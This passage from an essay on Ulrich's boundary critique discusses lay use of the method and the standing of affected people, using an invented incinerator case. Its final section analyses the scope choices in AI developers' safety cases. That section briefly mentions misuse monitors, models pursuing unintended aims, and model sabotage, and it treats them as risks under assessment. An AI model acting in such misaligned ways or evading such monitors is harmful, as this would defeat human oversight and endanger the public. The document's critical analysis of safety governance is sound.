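In a postscript to the 2020 chapter, Reynolds lists applications in agriculture, education, business management, information systems, public health and sustainable development, in countries from Saudi Arabia to Indonesia. He presents them as signs of growing *professional* recognition. The list shows that the framework has spread, but not who asked the questions in each case. One advantage he reports also benefits professionals, since it is hard to accuse practitioners of following a fixed agenda when the questions are the same everywhere.

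In software design, Becker and his co-authors combined the questions with a standard procedure for working out what a new system should do, and returned to them repeatedly as the work progressed. He found the combination "very powerful", but he was a designer judging a tool for designers, and he doesn't say in his description whether any of the system's future users asked a question.

The Swiss network td-net has come closest to presenting the method in a form laypeople can use. Its two-page guide, which the environmental scientist Christian Pohl wrote in 2020 and Ulrich reviewed, calls for at least one non-expert, who asks the questions, and one expert, with a moderator for larger groups. The web version adds a video demonstration. According to the guide, participants will gain a broader understanding of the proposed solution, but it gives no results from groups that have tried the method.

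None of these accounts reports a measured effect. As a modest first experiment, researchers could present the same plan to several groups of residents, give half of the groups an hour's training in boundary questions, and count how many undeclared assumptions each group gets the planner to admit. They could also ask the audience afterwards whom the plan would benefit, which would test Ulrich's remark about the slipping mask. Until somebody does this, the case for the method's effectiveness rests on its logic and on favourable reports from people who teach or practise it.

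### Whether people can use the questions

The method's own advocates partly support the master's student's finding that interviewees liked the questions but thought them wordy. Pohl's guide reprints all twelve questions without simplifying them, and warns that terms such as "witness", "guarantor" and "decision environment" may be hard to understand. It relies on the second half of each question to explain the first in plain language, but this doesn't always work. The eleventh question asks what secures "the emancipation of those affected from the premises and promises of those involved", and its second half is "where does (should) legitimacy lie?" A resident might do better with "If this goes wrong for us, what can we do about it?"

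Ulrich defended the wording in his reply to the student. He wrote that the questions are exactly as long as they need to be to define what each one means, and that interviewing people is perhaps not the best way to convey the power of the method. He may be right that people learn the method by using it, but a resident with a week to respond to a planning notice is in much the same position as the student's interviewees, who saw the questions before they had any practice.

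The trial in Guyana offers better evidence. When Ulrich and Reynolds first tested the questions there, participants understood them in very different ways, but they understood them better once they had a definite purpose, such as describing the future they wanted for the wetlands. The questions about legitimacy drew relatively few answers. English was a second language for most participants, and Ulrich and Reynolds add that people in that culture don't readily question legitimacy, which rests with the village elders. This is awkward for the method because the legitimacy questions are the ones about the people affected.

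Ulrich and Reynolds also rank the uses of boundary critique by difficulty, with challenging someone else's claim as the most advanced. Beginners are therefore likely to find the method hardest when they most need it. Ulrich may still be right that a challenge takes no more argumentative skill than most people have, but the only trial with affected people that he and Reynolds describe didn't get far enough to test this.

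Much of the difficulty lies in the checklist. The model questions about Guyana and Christian's question, "Is what you just said how it should be?", contain no technical terms. For social scientists, Reynolds has shortened the four groups of questions to who gets what, who owns what, who does what and who gets affected. Most people could use that version at a public meeting. Pohl's guide recommends preparing concrete questions about the plan beforehand, and Ulrich tells beginners to start with two or three techniques.

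Someone still has to turn the general question "who gets affected?" into a specific one about pumps. Trained analysts did this in Lambeth and Botswana, and in Guyana the researchers thought that useful discussion might develop "with appropriate facilitation". A residents' group without a facilitator could start from what its members already know about their own lives and look for where the plan contradicts it. The group is less likely to miss a practical problem such as the price of a pump, but it may miss assumptions that a trained analyst would find, such as the influence of the media in Lambeth.

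## The standing of the affected and the power to ignore them

A resident may ask a good question and still get no answer, because the chairman tells her that the matter doesn't concern her or because the planner ignores her. She needs standing to get past the chairman, meaning an entitlement to raise objections that others must take into account. She also needs some power over the planner to make him answer when he is unwilling, and several of Ulrich's critics say that his argument doesn't give her any.

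In an invented example, a county wants to build a waste incinerator and has three possible sites. Its consultant counts the people living within a two-kilometre circle around each site: 5,000 at Northfield, 3,000 at Millbrook and 1,000 at Eastwick. His report recommends Eastwick because an incinerator there would "affect the fewest people". A woman who lives three kilometres from the Eastwick site, usually downwind of it, asks why he drew circles when smoke drifts with the wind. If he counted the people downwind, Eastwick's figure would rise to 3,500 while the other two stayed the same, so Millbrook would have the fewest people affected.

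### Four senses of standing

Someone who says that the woman has standing could mean four different things.

Ulrich's argument is enough to entitle a resident to ask why the report ignores the wind. Nobody can dismiss her question because she is a layperson or lives outside the area the report covers. The question is the same whoever asks it, even though a meteorologist would know better than she does how far the smoke travels.

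The county may owe her an answer. The consultant wrote that Eastwick would affect the fewest people, so the ordinary duty to give reasons for one's assertions applies to him. It wouldn't apply to a county that announced only, "We have chosen Eastwick," because the county would have made no claim that she could say went too far. To demand reasons from an authority like that, she has to add the political premise that public bodies must justify their actions to the people who have to live with them.

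She may have a right to a say in the decision, for example through a vote, but finding a gap in the report doesn't give her that right. Ulrich seems to have seen this from the start. In the critique *The Relevance Ulrich's Critical Systems*, the Colombian physician and health researcher Vega Romero (2002) says that the 1983 book sets the polemical employment of boundary judgments beside a separate democratic principle, the sovereignty and equality of all citizens. On that principle, she has a vote because she is a citizen of the county, whether or not she has read the report. If she lives across the county line, she has no vote, like the people just outside the river town's limits.

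Finally, she may be able to sue, depending on local law. In *Sierra Club v. Morton* (1972), an environmental organisation wanted to stop a ski resort in Mineral King, a valley in California. The US Supreme Court held that a longstanding interest in a problem wasn't enough to bring the case, however good the club's objections to the resort were. The club had to show that the resort would harm it or its members.

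| Standing to… | What Ulrich's argument contributes | What else she needs |
|---|---|---|
| raise a question | All that she needs | Nothing |
| receive an answer | A reason why "trust the expert" isn't an answer | A rule that people must give reasons for their claims, or that public bodies must justify their acts |
| have a say in the decision | Proof that there is a choice to make | A principle about who should share in the choice |
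| sue | Perhaps the substance of her complaint | A law that lets her bring it |

Some laws already treat these entitlements separately. Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions that most European countries have joined, anyone can ask an authority for environmental information without stating an interest. The public can comment on projects such as large waste incinerators, and the authority must take "due account" of the outcome, but the public doesn't get a vote. The right to challenge a permit for such a project in court belongs to "the public concerned", meaning people who are affected by the decision, are likely to be affected by it, or have an interest in it. The treaty includes recognised environmental organisations in this group, which gives them broader standing than the Supreme Court allowed the Sierra Club.

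### What being affected adds

Ulrich says that everyone can question boundary judgments "with equal right". A student who lives two hundred kilometres away and will never smell the smoke may therefore ask about the wind too. Yet Ulrich designed his method for people affected by plans, and a quarter of his boundary questions are about them. If they have no more right to ask than the student, he needs to explain why being affected matters.

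Part of the explanation is that, as Flood and Jackson write, the moral shortcomings of a plan are easiest to see from the position of those who are affected but not involved. The student can also consider the plan from that position, by asking himself what the incinerator would be like for someone living downwind.

Their position matters more once the county responds. The consultant might say that the smoke is thin at three kilometres and that the county will offer cheap heating to every household downwind. The student may find this satisfactory, but only the people who will breathe the smoke can agree to it in return for the heating, and they can still ask his question if he drops it. An affected person's question is therefore no better than anyone else's, but she has something of her own to accept or refuse, and the legitimacy of the decision depends partly on whether the county respected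 that.

According to Vega Romero, the older version of Ulrich's theory, in his 1983 book, requires the affected to consent voluntarily to a plan's value assumptions, and their witnesses give this consent for them. The Sidewalk Toronto study takes the stricter view that nobody can consent on another person's behalf, and this view is better for adults. Children and future residents can't consent, so a witness can only report the harm to them and try to get it reduced.

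A witness also needs grounds for what he says, but the student can ask about the wind without any. If the student adds that people in Eastwick are terrified of the incinerator, he is making a claim about them, and anyone may ask how he knows.

An equal right to raise a challenge also doesn't entitle everyone to equal speaking time. If thirty people want to speak and the chairman can call only ten, he has good reason to call the people downwind before the student, because the county has to justify the smoke to them and not to the student. But he would be wrong to ignore the student's question for that reason if nobody else raised it.

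### Who counts as affected

Many people would go further and say that everyone downwind should have a vote. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin examined the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. He wanted a way to decide who should belong to a democratic body. The members can't settle that by voting, because they would first have to know who may vote.

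Who is affected depends on what the body decides. If the county builds at Eastwick, people in Northfield won't be affected, so only the people around Eastwick should have voted, but nobody could have known this until the vote was over. Goodin therefore argues for including everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, and he accepts that this could give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since nobody knows how to run such a system, he also discusses second-best arrangements, such as limiting what a body may decide or making it compensate the outsiders it harms.

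For the county, the principle might mean giving a vote to people near all three sites. The consultant counts 9,000 of them. The 5,000 in Northfield are a majority, so they could decide where the incinerator goes if they voted together. If the county counts people by wind direction, there are 11,500, and Northfield no longer has a majority. The woman's question about the circle is therefore also about whether Northfield can outvote everyone else. The consultant would have determined who could vote by choosing both the radius and the three sites. If the county had considered enlarging an old landfill instead, the people living beside it would also have had a claim to vote.

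The same circle appears in Ulrich's framework. In *Some summary reflections, doubts, and hopes through critical thinking critically considered*, Ivanov (1991), an information systems researcher at Umeå University in Sweden, observed that judgments about how things ought to be can be justified only through discussion among the involved and the affected, and ultimately through the consent of everyone who might be affected. Ivanov called this "paradoxically recursive". The circle is hardest to escape when people dispute who counts as affected, because the organisers have to know whom to invite before they can hold the discussion meant to settle that question.

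This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the discussion to *justify* the boundary. It is a smaller problem for someone challenging the boundary, which can be done without a complete list of participants. The woman can come forward and show that the list was wrong to omit her, but only because she has heard about the incinerator and suspects that the smoke will reach her. Someone who moves to Eastwick in five years can't do this, and neither can someone who doesn't know which way the wind blows. They depend on a witness, or on a stranger like the student who happens to ask.

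In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) test the idea that people have a claim to attention because something affects them. They examine the definition of a stakeholder in value-sensitive design, a method for considering human values early in the design of technology. Under this method, anyone who uses a system or is affected by it is a stakeholder, and designers should value every stakeholder's perspective. The test case is a program that predicts, for a judge, how likely a convicted defendant is to offend again.

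One of the thought experiments concerns the owner of a for-profit prison. If the program predicts too much reoffending, courts may send more people to prison, and he will make more money. He is clearly affected, so the definition wrongly counts him as a stakeholder. It implies that designers should value his perspective on how the program ought to work, and Ajmani and colleagues think hardly anyone would accept that. In the other thought experiment, the people of Earth have elected a legislator who lives on a planet light years away and is indifferent to what happens here. The program can't affect this alien, so the definition wrongly excludes it, even though the people chose it to make exactly such decisions.

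Part of the trouble is that the word "valued" covers several kinds of standing. The prison owner may ask whether the program counts arrests or convictions, and if the designers have claimed that it is accurate, they should answer him, but that doesn't mean his profits should count in the decision. The alien has authority to decide but isn't affected, so it has nothing to accept or refuse on its own behalf. Separating these entitlements makes the prison owner less of a problem, although somebody still has to explain why his profits don't count.

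Under Ulrich's categories, the prison owner would at first be among those whose interests the program serves, and the "ought" question would be whether it should serve them. But if the designers improve the program and courts send fewer people to prison, he loses money without having taken part in the design, and so becomes one of the affected. Which group he belongs to depends on the design, just as whether people in Northfield are affected depends on the county's decision.

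Ajmani and colleagues try to repair the definition by limiting it to people to whom the system has a moral or contractual obligation. This excludes the prison owner and, they argue, includes the alien. But they simply stipulate that the system has no special obligation to the prison owner, who would presumably dispute that. An election gives the alien authority over the program, but it isn't obvious that it gives the program an obligation to the alien. In another version, they adopt a principle from critical race theory that designers should give priority to marginalised groups, so a previously convicted person from a racial minority comes before the prison owner. Here too, a value judgment decides what being affected was supposed to decide. They are open about this, since they recommend thought experiments as a way to make such commitments explicit. By Ulrich's standards, an explicit commitment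 is better than a test that only looks factual.

### When the planner doesn't answer

After the woman asks about the wind, the consultant might say, "Thank you, we've noted that," and the county might sign the contract for Eastwick the next morning. Even if everyone in the hall understood that the report claimed too much, she would still have to live near the incinerator.

In 1991, Flood and Jackson asked why "the involved" should "bother" to take account of people who are affected but not involved. Throughout the twentieth century, social theorists had argued about which class or group has the power, the will and the interest to bring about a more rational society. They hadn't agreed, but they had treated the question as important. Flood and Jackson thought Ulrich rather neglected this question, and that this made his recommendations "somewhat utopian".

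Flood and Jackson also criticised his framework for examining the ideas in a plan without examining the material conditions that make some ideas prevail. They called it critical in the tradition of Kant and Hegel but not in that of Marx. In the county's case, the twelve questions can reveal that the consultant counted the people inside a circle, but they can't explain why land is cheap at Eastwick, why few people there can afford a lawyer, or why the county relies on a single waste company. Flood and Jackson accepted that the questions help point to such conditions, but the critic then has to explain them by common sense. They concluded that the framework suits simple cases of coercion and not the complex ones in which power works through the structure of organisations and society.

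Neither criticism shows a flaw in the argument itself. A sound objection remains sound when a powerful person ignores it, and the woman can find the gap in the report without a theory of why land is cheap. But Ulrich also offers his method as a practical means of emancipation, and whether planners can ignore objections matters a great deal to that aim.

Gerald Midgley, another systems researcher at Hull, made a more radical objection in 1997. He defined coercion as the "closure of debate". Since boundary critique is a kind of debate, people can't use it where someone has closed debate down, which is where they most need help. He concluded that systems practitioners should count campaigning and political action as part of their work. Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023) summarise his objection in a systematic review of 77 articles about the framework.

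Ulrich defines coercion differently, as "structural conditions that create an asymmetry of discursive chances". Hutcheson and colleagues quote this definition from 2003, along with his remark that such conditions are the rule in real discussions. By this definition almost any public meeting is coercive, including one where the consultant gets an hour to speak and the woman gets two minutes. Hutcheson and colleagues therefore suggest asking how much coercion each problem contains instead of sorting problems into coercive and non-coercive ones.

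The two definitions explain part of the disagreement. Ulrich designed his method for people at a disadvantage in a discussion, and it may help the woman use her two minutes well. Midgley is right that it can't help her if the county never holds a meeting. But the county in the example held a meeting, let her speak and recorded what she said. It didn't close the debate, and she may have won it, but the debate had no effect on the county's decision. This is probably the most common way to ignore people, and neither definition describes it well.

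In one case in the review, an authority did listen. Luckett applied the framework in 2006 to policies for checking the quality of higher education in South Africa, and the findings influenced the final policy. But Luckett was cautious about how far the framework had dealt with power, because the politics of a young democracy still dominated the outcome. Hutcheson and colleagues think that even under corruption or authoritarian rule, exposing how power works is the first step towards changing it. They may be right, but people who expose it in such places may suffer for it, and the review doesn't discuss whether a resident would be wise to ask the framework's questions there.

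### Power over what people can know

Vega Romero's objection is more fundamental, because he thinks power has already shaped the knowledge on both sides before anyone speaks. He draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who held that power and knowledge produce and reinforce each other. Vega Romero studied Ulrich while looking for a way to evaluate the social justice of Colombia's health reforms.

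He objects that the affected in Ulrich's model can only criticise the planner's proposal, not draw up their own. Because they need to give only "intuitive" reasons in a polemical argument, the planner keeps control of theory. This division of labour therefore preserves the inequality that Ulrich wanted to remove from the discussion.

Vega Romero's objection goes too far as a reading of Ulrich. Ulrich says that challengers don't need expert knowledge, and Vega Romero treats this as if he had said they couldn't use it. The American AIDS activists questioned the boundaries of drug trials and also learned enough to help redesign them. The objection is much better as a warning about practice. A county that knows Ulrich's argument might invite residents to an evening of "concerns and values" and leave the smoke model to the consultant. If residents asked to see the model, the county could use the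 argument to tell them that they don't need to.

Vega Romero also doubts that planners always choose their boundaries. Ulrich remarks that health planners usually plan hospital beds and find it hard to say what their health goals are. In Vega Romero's view, hospitals and "health" have separate histories, with different techniques, institutions and ways of talking, and it took a struggle between social forces to bring them together in one plan. A critic who asks a planner why he counts beds may make him admit that he could count something else, but this won't change the budgets, records and professions that make beds easier to count. Similarly, if the county's only weather station is at an airport forty kilometres away, the consultant may have drawn circles because nobody ever paid to measure the wind at Eastwick.

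Vega Romero says that power is absent from Ulrich's approach. That seems too strong, since his own footnotes give a definition from Ulrich's 1983 book, where power is a client's ability to impose a purpose on someone else. For Foucault, power also works through records, routines and accepted ways of knowing, and isn't mainly something that one person has and uses on another. Ulrich's definition covers the county that signs the contract but not the missing weather station.

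The critique's most troubling point is that the affected may strengthen the plan. Vega Romero argues that witnesses serve to validate and legitimise the planner's reasoning by making it more comprehensive. After the meeting, the consultant could replace his circles with a map based on the wind, add heating for the households downwind, and still recommend Eastwick on grounds of cost. The county could then write that it had consulted residents and revised its study in response. The new report would be more honest but also harder to oppose. Ulrich can fairly count the honesty as a gain, but a resident who wanted to stop the incinerator may feel that she has helped its supporters.

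Even so, Vega Romero doesn't reject the method. He thinks the polemical employment of boundary judgments can help people to resist, because it brings them face to face with planners, and he proposes to reinterpret it using Foucault. In his version, people would ask how a particular way of seeing the problem became dominant, and they wouldn't expect their different views to merge into a wider, shared judgment. In his later work, Ulrich uses discussion only to criticise and doesn't require agreement, which already puts him closer to this version than he was in the book Vega Romero was criticising.

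### Taking the question to the public

Ulrich's best reply to all these critics is that a boundary challenge doesn't depend on the planner's goodwill. Even Flood and Jackson describe it as a tool for making planners reflect when they "appear less than willing to do so". The audience has to see the point even if the planner won't concede it. *Beyond methodology choice* therefore argues that a good approach to systems thinking must give the public sphere its proper place. Ulrich expects that once people can see how selective a claim is, democratic institutions can do their work "in a meaningful way". If the consultant says nothing about the wind, the councillors will notice that he had no answer and may have to explain to voters why they relied on him.

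This gives planners a reason to respond, at least where they are accountable to people who are watching. In a 1983 passage that Vega Romero quotes, Ulrich goes further and calls for an institutional arrangement that makes planners and witnesses "mutually dependent for realizing their goals". A county that couldn't get its permit without the agreement of the people downwind would answer the woman. But those with the power to create such an arrangement often gain from not having it, which raises Flood and Jackson's question again.

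Without such an arrangement, the appeal to the public works only if there is a public occasion and somebody reports it, and the argument can't guarantee either. If the county discusses the contract in private to protect the company's commercial secrets, the woman has no audience. If it holds a meeting that no newspaper covers, forty people will know that the consultant had no answer, and the other voters will read that Eastwick affects the fewest people.

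She also needs documents, just as the woman in the river town needed the engineer's household figures. She could ask about the circles only because the report included a map. A law on access to information may help, though she has to know what to ask for, wait for it and perhaps argue about exemptions. The planner controls most of the evidence the public would need to see that he made a choice.

Skill in speaking is a more awkward condition, because Ulrich's argument was supposed to make it unimportant. The American political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000), distinguished between excluding people from a discussion and letting them in without taking them seriously. A nervous speaker with a strong accent may ask a good question and get polite silence. Her question is as valid as a barrister's would be, but Ulrich relies on the audience to put pressure on the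 planner, so the audience's opinion of her matters. His appeal to the public therefore brings back some of the inequality that he had removed from the argument itself.

Everyone has the same right to challenge a boundary judgment, which helps here because the woman can give her question to the student, a councillor or a local journalist, who can ask it just as properly as she could. Testimony is harder to pass on, because the student can't say what it is like to have asthma downwind of an incinerator. The *Brief Introduction* aims to give "ordinary people" critical competence, which is a slower remedy but would also help listeners recognise a good question when the speaker puts it badly.

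The public also has interests. The consultant's map puts the incinerator in Eastwick, but a map based on the wind would put it in Millbrook. The 3,000 people in Millbrook therefore have good reason to hope that nobody pursues the woman's question, and the 5,000 in Northfield are safe on either map. Most of the people near the three sites could understand her and still prefer the consultant's mistaken map. Ulrich is right that making a choice visible lets a democracy decide it knowingly, but the decision may still go against the smaller group.

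Public pressure isn't always the best way to win concessions, either. Smith and Midgley, in *Accommodation and critique*, describe a dilemma for people who want to change society. If lone researchers put criticism first, the people who would have to carry out the changes may refuse to cooperate. Putting agreement first makes some change more likely, but it will probably be less ambitious because the researchers have to keep the support of more conservative parties. Smith and Midgley are writing about researchers, but residents face a similar choice. A consultant who looks foolish in front of two hundred people may refuse to change his circles, whereas he might have agreed to check the wind in a quiet conversation beforehand. The woman could try the conversation first and keep the public question for later, provided that the county hasn't signed the contract by then.

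If the county ignores her even in public, she has to turn to the kind of action Midgley recommended, such as a petition, a protest or an election campaign, or to a lawsuit if the law allows it. Her question gives the campaigners a specific fault in the report to point to, but they will still need enough supporters, money or votes to make the county respond.

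## The scope choices in an AI developer's safety case

An AI developer that calls its model safe has decided which harms to look for, whose harms to count and how much risk to accept. These are boundary judgments, like the consultant's two-kilometre circle. A good place to find them is the developer's safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". The developer makes most of its boundary judgments when it defines that context.

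### Claim, context, argument and evidence

Suppose a firm installs a lift in a six-storey block of flats and has to show that it is safe. The firm begins with a top claim, the sentence it wants people to accept, such as "This lift is acceptably safe for carrying residents." It then states the context, which is that the lift carries up to eight people in normal use and a mechanic inspects it twice a year. The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that the firm can check. The firm might list three hazards (the car falls, the doors crush someone, passengers get trapped) and claim to have controlled each one. Finally, it attaches evidence to each smaller claim, such as brake tests, the force at which the doors reopen, and the time a mechanic takes to arrive.

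People can object to any of these parts. Someone who thinks the firm tested the brakes badly is disputing the evidence, and will probably need an engineer's help. A resident who can't manage the stairs may ask how she would get out in a fire. The firm replies that nobody should use a lift in a fire, so its case doesn't cover evacuation. That may be a sound engineering rule, but it means the top claim doesn't cover fires, when she would need the lift most. She can see this by reading the context, without knowing anything about brakes.

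Many engineers draw their safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format that researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. It has separate symbols for claims, context, assumptions and justifications, so readers can see where the firm gave a reason for a choice and where it assumed something. Ulrich would probably like this because it marks some of the justification break-offs, although the diagram still leaves out any hazard that nobody thought to list.

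### A product without a fixed use

Unlike the lift firm, the developer of a general-purpose model can't describe its product's use in one sentence, because the same model may help a child with homework, summarise a patient's notes and write code for a bank. Any list of uses the developer writes will soon be incomplete, because customers will find new ones.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, in *From Silos to Systems* (2024), met this problem when they applied System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method, to AI. In STPA, analysts decide which losses matter, draw a boundary around what somebody can control, and look for actions within it that could lead to a loss. One of their three cases was a text-to-image platform. They found that a boundary around "use of the demo" was too vague for them to determine whether anyone could control a given hazard, so they drew it around making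 and publishing one particular product, such as a storyboard for a video, where the artist chooses the prompts and decides whether to publish. This made the analysis possible, but its conclusions cover only that product, not the whole platform.

The large developers have mostly chosen instead to list a few disastrous outcomes and ask whether a model could help cause them, regardless of how customers otherwise use it. This is sensible because the list is short enough to test. But it changes the top claim to "safe with respect to these outcomes", and people can easily leave out the qualification when they repeat it.

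OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI doesn't present the reports it writes under the framework as full safety cases, but they have the same four parts. For a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon, the top claim is that OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The context is a threat model, which describes who might misuse the model and how. The argument might be that the model refuses such requests even when users try to trick it, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The evidence goes into a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

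OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

### Which harms the developers track

OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It chose them using five criteria. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to repair. OpenAI introduced these criteria in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it explained that risks that meet them are the ones to prepare for in advance.

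That is a good reason for the last criterion, up to a point. If a harm builds up slowly and people can still repair it, a developer can wait and respond. But somebody then has to notice the harm and be willing to pay for the repair. The harm to people who gradually come to rely on a chatbot's bad medical advice could fail to meet this criterion, even if it affects thousands of them.

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy that serves a similar purpose. According to the *System Card* (2026), a report Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4.8 model, tests under the policy covered chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and high-stakes misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists four risks for developers to assess: weapons of mass destruction,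 loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The three lists overlap heavily. A developer could defend its list by pointing to the others, but that would show only that the people who write such lists agree, and many of them consult one another.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it sets this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and it handles many smaller harms through other policies. This explains why the threshold is high, but not why it is set at thousands of people instead of hundreds.

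California's legislators chose a different threshold. Under the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a risk can be catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws. The document covers catastrophic risks as California defines them and systemic risks as the EU defines them. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

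### Whose harm counts

OpenAI's definition of severe harm counts a death in any country equally, but it measures economic damage in dollars, whatever the size of the country's economy. A loss of $200 billion is less than 1 per cent of the United States' annual output. A cyberattack that wiped out a year's output in a country with a $20 billion economy would do only a tenth of that damage, and would count as severe only if it also killed or gravely injured thousands of people. The engineer who measured flood damage in pounds made the same choice. OpenAI's reason for setting a high bar doesn't mention this effect on small economies.

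The EU's choice is more openly geographical. Its AI Act defines systemic risk partly by impact on the Union market. This is understandable because European legislators answer to people in Europe, but a model sold there can do harm anywhere.

A model can also harm people who are not near any disaster, such as those who live beside a data centre or sort disturbing material for the model's training. OpenAI's five criteria exclude these people without mentioning them, because noise and distress can be caused without a frontier model. A defender could say that planning and employment law already deal with these harms, but the developer's safety case leaves it to others to determine whether they do.

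### How much risk is acceptable

Calling something "acceptably" safe requires some idea of what risk people ought to accept. In other industries, officials have sometimes expressed this as a number. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death to impose on a member of the public, and 1 in a million a year as a level that people would broadly accept.

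Developers describe risk in words. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions is "very low but not negligible". Two readers could agree with that claim and have very different risks in mind, because a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 could both be called "very low". If a disaster would kill 10,000 people, the first means 10 expected deaths a year and the second means one expected death every ten years.

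The developers have a fair excuse, because nobody can estimate these probabilities as well as an engineer can estimate brake failures, and a made-up number would be worse than a vague word. They could still say what they would refuse to do. OpenAI's framework does this in part. It sets capability levels beyond which the company won't release a model without adequate safeguards. According to hugobowne's *Section 2*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's tests, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy moved from such yes-or-no thresholds towards overall assessments of risk in February 2026. An overall assessment can include more evidence, but it gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the developer to.

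### Compared with what

Safety claims often contain a hidden comparison. A new lift may be safer than the old one, or safer than the stairs. OpenAI uses several comparisons in the same framework. To decide which risks are "net new", it compares a world with frontier AI to a world with the tools available in about 2021. A model reaches the "High" level for biological weapons if it gives a novice real help beyond those tools. With this fixed baseline, next year's model won't look harmless merely because this year's is already dangerous.

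OpenAI also considers its rivals when it decides how strong its safeguards must be. If another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. OpenAI argues that the rival would have raised the risk to everyone and so reduced how much good OpenAI's safeguards could do. Before relaxing them, OpenAI must confirm what has happened, announce the change publicly, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

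The risk a model appears to add can depend heavily on what it is compared with. Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly chance of a certain attack is 1 in 1,000 without any frontier model, 5 in 1,000 after one developer releases a model with weak safeguards, and 5.5 in 1,000 after a second developer releases a similar one.

| Compared with | What the second model adds |
|---|---|
| A world with the first model | 0.5 in 1,000 |
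| A world with neither model | 4 in 1,000 |

The models are equally dangerous, so the first developer can now make the same argument by pointing to the second model. Each model adds only 0.5 in 1,000 to the risk in a world that contains the other, although together they have added 4.5 in 1,000. Both developers' calculations are correct. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might prevent this, depending on how large an increase OpenAI considers meaningful.

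Anthropic often compares a new model with one of its earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) says that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, and that it shows no new worrying tendencies. This comparison avoids repeating work, but the claim about Opus 5 then has the same scope as the claim about Fable 5. Anyone who thinks Anthropic left something out of its assessment of Fable 5 can make the same objection to its assessment of Opus 5.

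### Which users and settings the developer assumes

The Preparedness Framework focuses mainly on users who are attackers. OpenAI tests versions of its models that almost never refuse, with the best tools available, to approximate what a determined adversary could get out of them. It treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use it. OpenAI also considers misaligned models that cause harm by themselves. Neither part covers a well-meaning person who is hurt by following the model's advice.

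Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 states its scope unusually clearly. It covers threats that come largely from the model's own actions and excludes those in which people deliberately causing harm play a central role. This limit follows from the report's subject, sabotage by the model. But a person could also talk a model into sabotage, and the report does not assess that risk.

Sometimes a single model needs two safety claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use and has added safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. The claim "the model is safe" would be incomplete, because a reader needs to know which configuration it covers and who can access the other one.

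Settings also change after release. OpenAI makes a new assessment if it changes how people can use a model so much that its existing reports no longer apply, for example by letting users retrain the model or by adding significant features. Its examples are all changes that OpenAI itself makes, so they don't include a hospital starting to use an unchanged chatbot to decide which patients to see first, though the patients might consider this the largest change. Rismani and colleagues found that such expanding use is a source of hazards that traditional STPA doesn't usually cover, because engineers developed STPA for systems with fixed capabilities.

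### Training, testing and internal use

Developers used to focus most of their safety work on release, treating a model much like a lift, which can't hurt residents before the firm installs it. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. OpenAI added a stricter rule for "Critical" capabilities, which could create a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. If a model has them, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

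During 2026 OpenAI extended its safety work to earlier stages. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), it reported that it had paused access to a long-running model after staff using it internally saw new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. In August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as they become more capable.

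In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes them hard to do as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, reported that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

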